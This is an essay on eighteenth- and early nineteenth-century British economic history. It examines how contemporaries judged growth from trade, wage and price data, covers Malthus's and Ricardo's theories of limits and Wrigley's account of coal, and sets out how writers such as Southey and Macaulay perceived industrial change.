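Customs officers had recorded foreign trade every year since the 1690s. Deane calls these records the best and most comprehensive statistics for the eighteenth century. The officers valued most goods at fixed prices from around 1700, so inflation did not distort the totals. But these "official values" did not reflect the fall in the price of cotton cloth, so they increasingly exaggerated what it earned abroad.

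Anyone who studied these records in 1800 would have noticed a sharp upturn after 1782. Deane quotes the historian T. S. Ashton, who found that nine-tenths of the century's growth in cotton exports came in its last eighteen years, along with more than half the growth in coal shipments and copper mining. Some of this was recovery from a slump during the American war, but cotton exports kept climbing long after the recovery ended.

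Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, reports that writers in the 1780s noticed the cotton boom partly through the steep rise in imports of raw cotton and exports of finished goods. In 1824 William Huskisson, the minister in charge of trade, was still citing cotton exports to Parliament as evidence of the country's progress. Hardy thinks that relying on cotton figures led people to date industrial change from the first cotton mills and overlook the older, slower movement of workers into manufacturing and commerce.

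Nobody could have measured that movement, because no census collected reliable information on occupations until 1841. The trade returns showed extraordinary growth in cotton, but not how large cotton was compared with farming, building or domestic service. A reader could reasonably have concluded either that the whole economy would follow cotton or that cotton was an exception.

Later historians ran into the same difficulty. Deane and W. A. Cole published the first modern index of eighteenth-century output in their 1962 book, *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*. Harley explains in a review essay on the book that they had to use imports and exports to stand in for the output of the larger manufacturing industries, and population for most of farming and services. Their index speeds up in the 1780s because trade did. In another chapter, they estimated textile output directly and found that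 it rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of manufacturing more than doubled.

### Prices, poor relief and wages

Most people judged the economy by the price of bread and what they could earn. By those measures, it did badly for much of the period. A quarter of wheat, which is eight bushels, cost about 55 shillings in 1790, nearly 120 in 1801 and more than 126 in 1812. These increases were largely due to poor harvests and the war. From 1797 the Bank of England also no longer had to exchange its notes for gold, so it could issue more of them. By 1822 wheat had fallen to about 45 shillings, which ruined many farmers who had agreed to wartime rents.

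Parishes in England and Wales spent about £2 million a year on relief for the poor in the mid-1780s, £4 million in 1802–03 and nearly £8 million in 1817–18. Some of the increase came from higher food prices and a larger population. But the increase hardly looked like the beginning of general prosperity to the landowners and farmers who paid the poor rates.

Politicians assumed that living standards were falling. During the famine of 1795, the member of Parliament Samuel Whitbread proposed a minimum wage for farm labourers, and Pitt persuaded the Commons to reject it. According to *Minimum Wage Regulation Bill and the Political Arithmetic, 1795-1796* (Fukagai, 2005), both men relied on Richard Price's estimate that real wages had declined over the century, though they drew opposite conclusions about the state of farming.

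Modern estimates are only slightly less gloomy. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. As the table shows, wages in his figures were flat between 1800 and 1830 while output per worker kept rising. Allen named this pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

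| Great Britain | Output per worker, % a year | Real wage, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

The growth rate of output per worker more than doubled after 1800, just as wages stopped rising. Someone who judged the economy by wages would have concluded that it was doing worse than before.

The size of the gap between output growth and wage growth is in dispute. Crafts finds that Allen's own method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 percent, not 46. He also cites two other recent wage series that rise by 35 percent and 46.5 percent over the same sixty years, although he sees no good reason to prefer them. If either is right, workers shared fully or almost fully in the growth. But historians needed two centuries of research to produce these series, and even the fastest-growing one rises by only about 0.6 percent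 a year, which a labourer in 1820 would have had trouble detecting.

Economists also disagree about why wages lagged. Some blame the war, bad harvests, and then the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive by restricting grain imports. Allen thinks the lag was part of the growth itself, because new machinery made capital more valuable and the gains went first to its owners, who reinvested them. He estimates that the gross return on capital rose from near 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Crafts accepts that profits took a growing share of national income, but finds that the increase came at the expense of landowners and that labour's share hardly changed.

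On either account, an observer would have learned more from profits than from wages. But manufacturers kept their profits secret, and Smith's method of inferring profits from interest rates no longer worked, because interest rates did not rise with the return on capital. The law still capped rates at 5 percent, and Allen cites evidence that at least one London bank rationed its loans when it could not charge more.

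Even in cotton, workers' pay did not show a boom. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, which draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that handloom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820. Cotton factory workers earned around 120 pence throughout. Other figures varied by region. Deane notes that the Yorkshire woollen industry grew while East Anglia's declined, and that a study of eighteenth-century wages in London, Lancashire and the South West found no common trend.

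### The start of official statistics

In 1832 the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce, set up a statistical office under George Richardson Porter. Until then, anyone who wanted figures on the economy had to search parliamentary papers, which printed whatever a committee or a member had happened to ask for. Porter's staff began to collect these figures into regular volumes of tables on revenue, population and trade.

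Porter used this material for his own book, *The Progress of the Nation*, which appeared in three volumes between 1836 and 1843, after Ricardo and Malthus had died. It followed population, production, trade, public revenue and consumption from the beginning of the century, and for the first time a reader could see the growth of many industries in one place. Porter did not add these figures up into a yearly figure for national output, and no one did for another century.

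Official record-keeping improved at about the time that income per head began to grow by more than 1 percent a year. *What Was the UK GDP Then?* combined the estimates available around 2000 and could extend a continuous annual series back only to 1830. For earlier years it had only isolated figures.

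## Malthus and Ricardo, 1798 to 1823: a theory in which growth had to stop

Better figures might not have changed Malthus's and Ricardo's minds. Smith had thought the limit to growth was distant. Malthus and Ricardo explained in more detail why an economy should reach it, and in their theory growth itself brought the limit closer.

### Malthus on population and food

Malthus wrote his *Essay* against William Godwin and the marquis de Condorcet, who expected reason to improve human life without end. He argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in each period, while the food supply can at best grow arithmetically, adding the same amount in each period. His example of nearly unchecked growth was the American colonies, where the population doubled every twenty-five years. If population and food both start at 1, and food grows by 1 every twenty-five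 years, then after a century population would be 16 and food 5.

No real country could reach those numbers, because people cannot live without food. Malthus concluded that something must always be holding population down. Either more people die, from hunger, disease or war, or fewer are born because couples marry later. When wages rise above what a family needs to live, people marry earlier and more of their children survive. Twenty years later, more workers are competing for jobs and for the produce of the same land, so wages fall back and the larger population is no better off than before.

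A growing economy was therefore no evidence against Malthus. Total output could rise for generations while labourers went on living as their grandparents had.

Harris (2007), in *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth*, identifies timing as the theory's weak point, because children take many years to become workers. If employers expanded quickly, they would bid up wages and use up their own profits long before the extra children were old enough to work. Fast growth would need another supply of labour, such as migrants or workers displaced by machines. Karl Marx rejected Malthus's mechanism for this reason.

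### Ricardo on rent and profit

Ricardo adopted the idea that population keeps wages near subsistence, and asked what would happen to profits. He was writing during a political fight over grain imports. Grain prices had collapsed after the huge harvest of 1813 and the peace of 1814, and landowners wanted Parliament to restrict imports, which it did in the Corn Law of 1815. According to the editor's notes in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, Malthus, the lawyer Edward West, the soldier and economist Robert Torrens, and Ricardo all published pamphlets in February 1815 that explained rent by diminishing returns. West's pamphlet appeared eleven days before Ricardo's and contained the same theory of profits, but Ricardo's letters show that he had worked the theory out independently by 1814.

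Suppose ten labourers need 100 quarters of wheat a year to support their families. A farmer pays them this amount in advance as their wage and has no other costs. On the best land the ten men grow 150 quarters, so the farmer makes a profit of 50 on a capital of 100, or 50 percent.

As farmers reinvest their profits, they hire more men, and the population grows to supply them. Once the best land is full, the next ten men must work poorer land, where they grow only 140 quarters and their employer makes a 40 percent profit. He would pay up to 10 quarters a year to farm the best land instead, since he would still make 40 percent there. The owner of the best land can therefore charge 10 quarters in rent, which lowers the first farmer's profit to 40 percent as well. Each time cultivation spreads to worse land, rents rise and profits fall again. All quantities in the table are in quarters of wheat.

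| Labourers employed | Output of the last ten | Total output | Wages | Rent | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 20 | 140 | 290 | 200 | 10 | 80 | 40% |
| 30 | 130 | 420 | 300 | 30 | 90 | 30% |
| 40 | 120 | 540 | 400 | 60 | 80 | 20% |
| 50 | 110 | 650 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10% |
| 60 | 100 | 750 | 600 | 150 | 0 | 0% |

With sixty labourers, wages and rent take up the whole crop. Growth would stop before that, because nobody takes the trouble and risk of investing for almost no profit. If farmers want a return of at least 10 percent, they stop hiring at fifty men, and the economy reaches the stationary state, with only the landlords having gained much from the growth.

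Harris writes the rule for the rate of profit as *r* = *F*′(*L*)/*w*\* − 1, where *F*′(*L*) is the output that the last labourer adds and *w*\* is the subsistence wage. At thirty labourers this gives 130/100 − 1, or 30 percent. If capitalists reinvest a share *α* of their profits, capital grows at the rate *αr*. The growth rate therefore falls with every step, even though output keeps rising.

An observer who arrived when thirty men were at work would have found output, employment, rent and total profits all higher than ever before. The sign of trouble was the falling *rate* of profit, which nobody could measure. Ricardo noticed the same pattern in his own, more elaborate table of 1815, which has eight grades of land. The rate of profit falls from 50 to 11 percent. Total profits rise to 275 quarters at the fifth step and then fall to 205½, while rents rise from zero to 314½. He called this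 "exceedingly curious" and believed that nobody had noticed it before.

Better farming can postpone the end of growth. Suppose an improvement raises output on every grade of land by 20 percent. With fifty labourers, the rate of profit rises from 10 to 32 percent, and farmers start hiring again. At sixty labourers, the rate is down to 20 percent. Another ten would grow 108 quarters, compared with 90 before the improvement, and hiring them would lower the rate to 8 percent. The improvement has therefore moved the limit from fifty labourers to sixty.

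Improvements could remove the limit altogether only if they kept coming as fast as population growth increased the pressure on land. In 1815 Ricardo thought they would not, and wrote in a footnote that the causes making corn harder to grow were "in constant operation", while marked improvements in farming happened less often. His conclusion depends on this judgement about the pace of invention. The judgement was fair for the past, since productivity in England had grown since 1600, but far more slowly than population was growing by the time he wrote.

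### Why cotton mills could not refute the theory

Ricardo thought the profits of farming governed profits everywhere, so his example applied to more than farmers. If cotton spinning paid 30 percent and farming 20, people would move their money into spinning until competition brought its profits down.

Expensive food also cut the manufacturer's profits, because he had to pay higher wages. In *On Profits*, the sixth chapter of his *Principles*, Ricardo supposes that wheat rises from £4 to a little over £5 a quarter. A manufacturer with a capital of £3,000 still sells his goods for £720, because they take no more labour to make than before. But his ten workers now need £274 to live on instead of £240, so his profit falls from 16 percent to just under 15. If wheat reached £20 a quarter, wages would take the entire £720. Ricardo said that he had chosen these numbers "at random" to illustrate the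 principle, and that very low profits would stop investment long before wheat became so expensive.

New machinery in a trade like cotton made little difference to this process. The first manufacturer to use a machine earns unusual profits, but once his rivals copy it, the price of the goods falls and profits return to normal. Everyone gains from cheaper cloth, but Ricardo argued in 1815 that machinery and the division of labour in manufacturing "have no effect on the rate of profits", because they do not make food easier to grow.

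Ricardo had to qualify this slightly, because labourers buy clothes as well as food. In his example of 1817, a labourer spends only half of his £24 wage on wheat when it costs £4 a quarter. Cheaper clothes would allow employers to pay lower money wages and keep more profit. Ricardo accepted that better machinery for making necessaries could check the fall in profits. But he thought the price of food mattered most in the long run, because manufacturers could increase the supply of everything else "almost without limit".

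That phrase makes it hard to argue that Ricardo underestimated industry. In another chapter of the *Principles*, on the effects of accumulation, he says people's desire for furniture, dress and ornament has no bounds. Capital could therefore keep expanding in those trades as long as the country could feed the workers. The import figures for raw cotton would not have contradicted his theory.

### Machinery and the labourer

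Ricardo later wrote one of the first serious analyses of how machines affect workers. In 1821, ten years after the Luddites began breaking textile machines, he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of the *Principles*. He had believed that labour-saving machinery benefited every class, but he now wrote that he had been mistaken and that workers who feared machines were often right.

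Ricardo imagines a capitalist who pays £13,000 a year in wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, and he lives on the £2,000 difference. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, so he is no poorer. After taking his usual £2,000, however, he has only £5,500 left to pay wages, 58 percent less than before. From then on the machine and the remaining workers need to produce only £7,500 a year to cover their wages and his profit. His income is unchanged, but the output of necessaries has halved and many of his workers have no job.

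Ricardo added several qualifications. Inventors usually introduce machines gradually, and capitalists pay for them out of new savings instead of taking money from existing wages. Cheaper goods also make it easier to save, and the savings eventually pay for more workers. A country that discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad, where it would employ no British workers. He also expected machines to spread as the economy grew. "Machinery and labour are in constant competition," he wrote, and each rise in food prices would push up wages and give employers more reason to use machines. He thought manufacturers therefore had more reason to use them in England than in America, where food was cheap.

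Davis, in *Ricardo's Theory of Profit and the Third Edition of the Principles*, argues that the chapter overturns much of the theory Ricardo is known for. In that theory, profits fall because employers must pay higher money wages as food becomes more expensive. If employers can replace workers with machines, wages need not rise in that way. But Ricardo kept the earlier chapter on profits in the same edition, and used the new one to ask who would gain or lose from machinery. He did not ask whether machinery might keep growth going indefinitely.

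In his own *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), Malthus observed that when an invention makes goods cheaper, people usually buy so much more of them that the trade employs more workers than before. He gave cotton as the outstanding example. He also credited steam engines with helping Britain through the war with France. But he worried that manufacturers might run out of customers, and he thought that much of the benefit of the cotton machinery would have been lost without large foreign markets.

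### The Dutch precedent

According to Wrigley, these economists had an accurate theory of an economy that was just ceasing to exist. He calls it an "organic economy", one that gets its food, its raw materials and nearly all its energy from plants and animals, and therefore from land. Wool, leather and timber came from the land, and even iron required woodland, because ironmasters smelted it with charcoal. Macfarlane, in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, quotes Wrigley's estimate that making 10,000 tons of iron this way meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland. Each working horse also needed about five acres of land for fodder. Expanding one kind of production therefore left less land for the others.

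Contemporaries could see how such an economy behaved by looking at the Netherlands. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, shows how closely England had been following the Dutch, a century or more behind. About 25 percent of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people in 1600, and about 34 percent in 1700. England reached 27.5 percent only in 1800. About 40 percent of Dutch workers were in farming in the 1670s, and England's share had fallen to that level by 1800. In the later seventeenth century Dutch incomes were perhaps 30 to 40 percent higher than English ones, and England probably did not catch up until after 1750.

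The Dutch economy then lost momentum towards the end of the seventeenth century and stopped advancing. By 1800 the share of people living in towns had dropped back below 30 percent. The Dutch were still rich, and no disaster had destroyed their economy. They still had free markets, productive farms and plenty of capital, but few profitable new uses for that capital, as Smith had inferred from their low interest rates. An economist in 1800 who expected England to stop advancing too was extrapolating from the most successful economy of the previous two centuries.

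The Dutch case shows that a rich commercial country could stop growing, but it does not show that diminishing returns on land were the reason. Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude, the historians who supply much of Wrigley's Dutch evidence, attribute the slowdown to causes typical of a modern market economy rather than a pre-industrial one. Dutch merchants also imported large quantities of Baltic grain, so the quality of Dutch soil did not by itself limit how many people the country could feed.

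Wrigley puts more weight on fuel. The Dutch had large deposits of peat, which gave them cheap heat for breweries, brick kilns and salt refineries. Peat is plant matter that has built up over thousands of years, so a country that burns it can get far more energy than one year's growth of wood would provide. He thinks peat let the Dutch economy grow further than other organic economies, though only for a time. England had coal, which had built up over millions of years.

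### Coal

Wrigley estimated the energy people in England and Wales used from all sources, including workers' food and their animals' fodder. The table uses his figures as VoxEU printed them, in terajoules a year, but combines some columns and adds coal's share of the total.

| Period | People and draught animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total | Coal, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
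| 1561–70 | 35,960 | 21,490 | 750 | 6,930 | 65,130 | 11 |
| 1650–9 | 53,780 | 22,200 | 1,780 | 39,060 | 116,820 | 33 |
| 1700–9 | 60,110 | 22,480 | 2,350 | 84,000 | 168,940 | 50 |
| 1750–9 | 63,370 | 22,560 | 4,110 | 140,810 | 230,850 | 61 |
| 1800–9 | 76,100 | 18,540 | 13,760 | 408,680 | 517,080 | 79 |
| 1850–9 | 117,890 | 2,240 | 26,060 | 1,689,100 | 1,835,300 | 92 |

The land could not have supplied this much energy. *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* (2005), a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's essays, reports that replacing the coal Britain burned in 1800 would have taken 15 million acres of woodland. Coal use in England and Wales roughly quadrupled over the next fifty years, so at the same rate of conversion, replacing it in the 1850s would have taken about 60 million acres. England and Wales have only 37 million. Wrigley says that even in theory, the plants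 of the whole United Kingdom could have captured no more energy in a year than 40 million tons of coal contain, and British miners dug 287 million tons in 1913.

Coal at first only replaced firewood. People burned it to heat their homes, boil salt and bake bricks, while men and horses still did nearly all the heavy work. The steam engine made it possible to use coal for that work too, by turning heat into motion. Wrigley argues that earlier growth had always made further growth harder, because all uses of land competed with one another, and that coal gradually removed this obstacle. He claims only that coal kept growth from ending, not that it made the economy speed up at once.

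This kind of change is very hard to see while it is happening. Coal use per head had been doubling about every fifty years since the reign of Elizabeth I, "a remarkably uniform rate" according to VoxEU, so no single decade clearly marked the end of the old limit. Coal already supplied half of all energy before Smith was born, and about four-fifths when Ricardo published his *Principles*. Both men knew it well as a fuel. By the end of the seventeenth century, about half the tonnage of the English merchant fleet was used to carry it down the coast. But neither could have drawn up Wrigley's table, even with perfect records, because it adds bread, hay, firewood and coal together in one unit, and physicists did not develop the general concept of energy until the middle of the nineteenth century.

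One objection is that the scarce thing in Ricardo's model is food, which coal and steam engines don't produce. Wrigley's answer is partly that coal freed land for crops and animals, because people would otherwise have needed that land for fuel. He also gives a great deal of credit to farming itself, where output per worker doubled between 1600 and 1800. Coal could also help by letting Britain make cheap goods to trade for other countries' grain, which fits Ricardo's own reasoning.

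Wrigley's explanation is also deliberately incomplete. His book on energy mostly sets aside the law, political institutions and the growth of science, and he says that historians cannot weigh such causes against one another. According to the review in Times Higher Education, Ricardo's vision would have come true if Britain had not switched to mineral energy. That may be right, but there is no way to test it.

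### Did the theory rule out an industrial revolution?

Wrigley writes that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were "unanimous in dismissing the possibility" of what people later called an industrial revolution. In *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter of a later book, he says that they explicitly rejected the idea of exponential growth and saw no reason why most people should be better off at the end of an expansion than at its beginning. On this reading, they had thought carefully about whether growth could continue and had concluded that it could not.

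The charge fits Ricardo's account of a country that must feed itself. In such a country, he wrote, "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land", would make the lower return to capital and labour permanent. But he did not think Britain had to feed itself. He wrote the 1815 essay to persuade Parliament to let in foreign corn, which would raise profits and allow capital to keep growing. In the *Principles* he added that a small, fertile country could accumulate a lot of capital without much fall in profits if it imported food freely. He also said that improvements in farming had "happily checked" the fall in profits at repeated intervals.

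Ricardo went further in an article on the national debt, published in a supplement to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1820. He wrote that even the richest country in Europe was still far from the point at which growth must end, and that if it could exchange its manufactures for foreign food, it was difficult to say where the limit would be. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that he dismissed the possibility of long growth. Harris notes that scholars dispute how far Ricardo meant the stationary state as a prediction. The idea also served as a warning about the Corn Laws and the landlords who gained from them.

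Even so, Ricardo's solution was to use more land, in other countries. Britain could import grain from Poland or America, but by the same theory diminishing returns would set in again once the best foreign land was in use. He never suggested that invention might be steady enough to outpace them. Imports could delay the limit for a very long time, which might be as good as removing it for practical purposes, but only if Parliament changed the Corn Laws. While those laws stood, he expected profits to fall and rents to rise, and neither happened on the scale he feared.

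Malthus changed his mind too, mainly about population. Macfarlane points out that when Malthus gathered evidence for the much larger second edition of the *Essay*, published in 1803, he realized that England did not fit his 1798 model. English couples married late and many people never married, so births did not automatically rise to absorb every gain in income. Malthus now thought a lasting improvement in living standards was possible if people remained cautious about marriage, but only within the limits set by the land.

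Malthus's timing was unlucky. By the early nineteenth century England's population was growing fast enough to double in just over forty years, a rate almost without precedent in Europe, yet real wages did not fall as both versions of his theory implied they would. Contemporaries could easily miss this during a war, when bread was at famine prices.

Malthus and Ricardo therefore did see the machines. Both wrote about them at length, and Ricardo revised a settled opinion because of them. But they largely failed to see how growth could escape the limits of the land, though Ricardo came surprisingly close. In the chapter on rent in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he asks why people pay to use land but not air, water or the pressure of steam. He answers that land is scarce and varies in quality, while these other "natural aids", which engines could use to save an enormous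 amount of labour, are "inexhaustible". A page earlier he had explained that a payment for coal is not true rent either, because the buyer takes the coal away, whereas the powers of the soil remain. He had described a source of power that did not depend on the soil, and the fuel that drove it, but he used them only to clarify the definition of rent.

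## Those who did see a transformation, 1767 to 1835

Other writers gave the machines more importance than Ricardo did, and some wrote of a "revolution" before he had published anything. McCloskey concludes that only non-economists recognized at the time that something unprecedented was happening. The evidence is a set of quotations that historians have repeated from book to book. In context, many of them mean something narrower than they seem to, or something different.

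### Pottery, cotton and the Millennium

The earliest example comes from Josiah Wedgwood, the maker of fine china, who wrote to his friend Thomas Bentley in 1767 that "a revolution was at hand". McCloskey, who takes the line from Mokyr, adds that Wedgwood meant a revolution in making pottery. Wedgwood was helping to bring that revolution about, so he was well placed to see it.

Richard Price, who believed that England was losing people, came closest to describing growth that feeds on itself. On 25 April 1787 he preached in London to supporters of a new college for religious dissenters. In the printed sermon, *The Evidence for a Future Period of Improvement*, he says that "it is the nature of improvement to increase itself", because each advance makes people more capable of the next. He also says that knowledge has no limit, and he compares progress to a falling body that keeps gaining speed.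 Some modern theories of growth contain a similar feedback, in which the stock of knowledge can keep growing by a steady percentage for ever if every discovery makes later ones easier.

But Price was thinking of science, religion and politics, not factories. His example of cumulative progress was science, in which Bacon prepared the way for Boyle, and Boyle for Newton. He based his hopes for the future on the spread of religious toleration, the separation of church and state in America, the decline of papal power and a growing distaste for war. He took all this as a sign that the Millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ that the Bible foretells, was "hastening", and that nations might soon stop fighting. But six years later Britain and France began a war that lasted, with short breaks, until 1815.

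The journalist William Combe was the first of these writers to connect the word "revolution" with cotton. In a passage he added to a 1789 edition of *The Origin of Commerce*, Adam Anderson's long history of trade, he wrote that Arkwright's invention had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain", and reported that a single water wheel could spin more than 4,000 threads at once. Combe wrote of Great Britain even though the machine was in use in only a few northern valleys. Hardy thinks this habit of speaking in national terms, common at the time, blurred the difference between local and general change.

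Anderson, who had finished the rest of the book in 1764, believed instead that British commerce had been growing strongly since the middle of the seventeenth century. *The making of Industrial Britain* (Hardy, 2016) quotes his remark that these advances had "not been sudden, but gradual", which he took as a sign that they were solid. The merchant Joshua Gee had written in 1729 that the rise of manufactures began under Elizabeth I, and Smith used much the same dates. Modern research partly supports this older view. Leigh Shaw-Taylor and Wrigley estimate that manufacturing and building already employed 37.7 percent of working people in England around 1710, though some of them also did farm work. Readers of the new edition in 1789 therefore found accounts of both a slow rise and a sudden break, and neither was simply wrong.

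The young chemist Humphry Davy was more hopeful in *A Discourse introductory to a Course of Lectures on Chemistry*, a lecture he gave at the Royal Institution in London on 21 January 1802. He told his audience to expect "a bright day of which we already behold the dawn". McCloskey prints this as a day of which "we already are beyond the dawn", which makes Davy seem to announce something that has already arrived. Davy was thinking partly of industry. He said that manufacturers who used to despise science now adopted new processes if they saved labour, and that scientists and manufacturers were becoming more alike. He discussed farming, metalworking, bleaching, dyeing, tanning, pottery and glass, but not cotton mills or steam engines.

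Davy also gave a reason why progress would not reverse, which few other observers tried to do. He argued that printing had spread knowledge so widely that only a great physical change to the globe could destroy the arts and sciences. But he expected only moderate progress. In the same passage he dismissed as "delusive dreams" the idea that people could improve without limit and abolish labour, disease and even death. Malthus had attacked similar hopes four years earlier.

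The poet Robert Southey saw the break more clearly than any of them, and hated it. In the *Quarterly Review* in 1812 he wrote that the lower orders had changed very little between the Reformation and about 1770, but that in the last forty years "a tremendous change has been going on". He blamed machinery and the growth of manufactures, which he said had gone further in Britain than in any other country or earlier age. Southey had no statistics and disliked economics, but his date fits well with the arrival of factory spinning.

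### A boom made by war?

Two years later Patrick Colquhoun, the magistrate who tried to add up the wealth of the empire, wrote that nobody could look at the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years "without wonder and astonishment". He gave some credit to the steam engine and more to the machinery for cotton and wool. He noted that progress had been especially rapid since the start of the war with revolutionary France, which Britain joined in 1793.

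Patriots liked this because it suggested that British industry was winning the war. But it also gave people reason to doubt that manufacturers' success would last once peace came. The fighting had ravaged most of Western Europe but spared Britain, the government was buying iron and cloth for its forces, and the navy kept enemy merchants off the seas.

Trade slumped after peace came in 1815. Hardy reports that people had already worried that the success of manufactures was artificial, and that the bad years of the late 1810s seemed to prove them right. Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, published his *Observations on the Effect of the Manufacturing System* in 1815. In *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, Riello and O'Brien (2004) say that Owen and Colquhoun had some sense that their society was breaking decisively with tradition. They think the sources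 don't support saying the same of very many Britons, even over the next three or four decades.

The economy recovered in the early 1820s without a war, which people had suspected of causing the earlier growth. In Hardy's account, this is when opinion changed. People could look back over fifty years of industrial progress and conclude that it would have happened even without war.

In the 1820s ministers began to speak publicly of the transformation. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left the country before 1792 and now returned would find its "whole face" altered. William Huskisson told the Commons in 1824 that nothing in the history of commerce compared with the rise in cotton exports since 1780. That year both men supported a campaign to put a statue of James Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honour no inventor had received before. Hardy is persuaded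 by the historian Christine MacLeod's argument that this campaign was crucial in creating the idea of an Industrial Revolution. Ricardo sat in the Commons from 1819 until his death in 1823, so he had ample opportunity to hear how much the country had changed.

The recovery showed that British industry could grow without a war, but not that it would keep growing, though it must have seemed stronger proof at the time. Much of the evidence still came from cotton. In December 1825 a financial panic broke dozens of English banks. Hardy finds that the new belief in a lasting advance based on cotton and steam survived such setbacks and became orthodoxy in the following years.

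### Macaulay's review of Southey

Southey did not accept it. In 1829 he published a book of conversations between himself and the ghost of Sir Thomas More, in which he argued that English people had been happiest in the generation before the Reformation. He wrote that manufacturing had degraded them since, and that the country appeared to be heading for destruction. The following January Thomas Babington Macaulay, then 29 and later the most popular historian in England, attacked the book in the *Edinburgh Review*. Econlib reprints most of his essay.

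Southey had compared farming with manufacturing by looking down from a hillside near his home in the Lake District. The old cottages had rose bushes and beehives, while the new ones built for factory workers stood "naked, and in a row". Macaulay replied with figures. In the year to March 1825, poor relief cost about 20 shillings per inhabitant in Sussex, which was farming country, but only 5 in the West Riding of Yorkshire and 4 in Lancashire, where the mills were. In Manchester, annual deaths had fallen from about one person in 28 in the middle of the eighteenth century to one in 45 by the time Macaulay wrote.

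The figures on death rates and poor relief were better evidence than rose bushes, but they proved less than Macaulay thought. A fast-growing town attracts young adults, who seldom die, so its death rate can fall without anyone becoming healthier. Many southern parishes also used poor relief to top up farm wages, so spending per head partly reflected local policy.

Macaulay's claims about wealth were much less accurate. He wrote that the country's population had grown tenfold and its wealth a hundredfold, which would make the average person ten times as rich. He gave no starting date, but the passage compares his own time with the sixteenth century. According to Maddison's estimates, which McCloskey prints, the population of the United Kingdom grew by a factor of 3.4 between 1600 and 1820 and income per head by a factor of about 1.75, so total income grew only about sixfold.

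Macaulay's main argument, which did not depend on these numbers, was that people had been predicting ruin for two centuries. In 1640 they said that taxes of a million pounds a year would beggar the country. In 1783 every statesman despaired over a national debt of £240 million, yet the country had since grown rich enough that it could have paid off that sum several times over if it had not borrowed more. He wrote that everyone knew things had improved up to the present, but "nobody seems to reckon on any improvement during the next generation".

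Macaulay then tried to show how strange a correct forecast would have sounded. He imagined someone telling Parliament after the financial crash of 1720 that by 1830 London would be twice as large, the death rate would have halved, coaches would run from London to York in a day, and people would be starting to travel without horses. Members, he thought, would have believed this about as much as they believed *Gulliver's Travels*. He then described a 1930 that he expected his readers to find insane, but protected himself by adding, "We prophesy nothing".

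| Macaulay's picture of 1930 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fifty million people live in the British Isles | Nearly right: about 49 million, including all of Ireland |
| They are better fed, clothed and housed than in 1830 | Right |
| Sussex and Huntingdonshire are richer than the richest parts of the West Riding were in 1830 | Almost certainly right |
| Farmers cultivate the tops of Ben Nevis and Helvellyn | Wrong |
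| Every house has machines based on principles unknown in 1830 | Partly right: electrical machines existed, but most homes had no mains electricity |
| Railways have replaced all roads, and all travel is by steam | Wrong |
| The national debt of 1830 looks small enough to pay off in a year or two | Right, but the First World War had added a far larger one |

McCloskey calls the forecast "exactly right", which is too generous. McCloskey's quotation uses ellipses to omit the predictions about railways and farms on Ben Nevis, which were wrong, and the one about the debt. The forecast is still impressive. On Maddison's figures, income per head had already risen about 2.6-fold by 1913.

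The population figure was the easiest part to predict. At its average growth rate for 1820–50, the United Kingdom's population would have reached about 53 million by 1930. Macaulay was also lucky that two large departures from that rate cancelled out. Ireland's population fell from nearly eight million in 1831 to little more than four million a century later, after famine and emigration, while Great Britain's almost tripled.

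Macaulay's predictions about technology were most accurate when they were vague. He did not say what the new household machines would do or how they would work, and Michael Faraday discovered the principle of the electric generator the next year. He was more specific about transport, predicting that the steam railway, the most exciting technology of 1830, would carry all travel in 1930. By then Britain had more than a million private cars.

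Macaulay noticed that the government's revenue in 1830 equalled the entire debt that had frightened Parliament in 1720. The same thing happened over the next century, and by around 1930 the government collected roughly as much in a year as the entire debt of 1830, which was about £800 million. But the great-grandchildren of Macaulay's generation did not feel free of debt, because by then it was more than nine times as large as in 1830.

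His most revealing mistake was about the mountains. He imagined that farmers would climb the highest peak in Britain to feed fifty million people. This matches Ricardo's prediction that farming would spread to worse and worse land, but leaves out the falling profits Ricardo expected. In fact, Britain came to import much of its food, as Ricardo had recommended.

Macaulay was therefore right about the future without having an explanation for it. He relied on a "natural tendency" of people to find the truth and of societies to improve, and said he knew no country that had become poorer over fifty years of peace and tolerable government. That rules out decline but not a standstill. A Dutch optimist could have used the same argument in 1670, just before the Dutch economy stopped advancing. Macaulay did consider the Dutch, but suspected they were still getting richer while others overtook them.

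Macaulay also did not think that anything special had begun in the 1770s. "A single breaker may recede; but the tide is evidently coming in," he wrote, and by his account it had been coming in since the Middle Ages. He was right about where the country was going, partly because he saw no break, whereas Southey had dated the break correctly but was wrong about where it would lead.

### What each of them recognized

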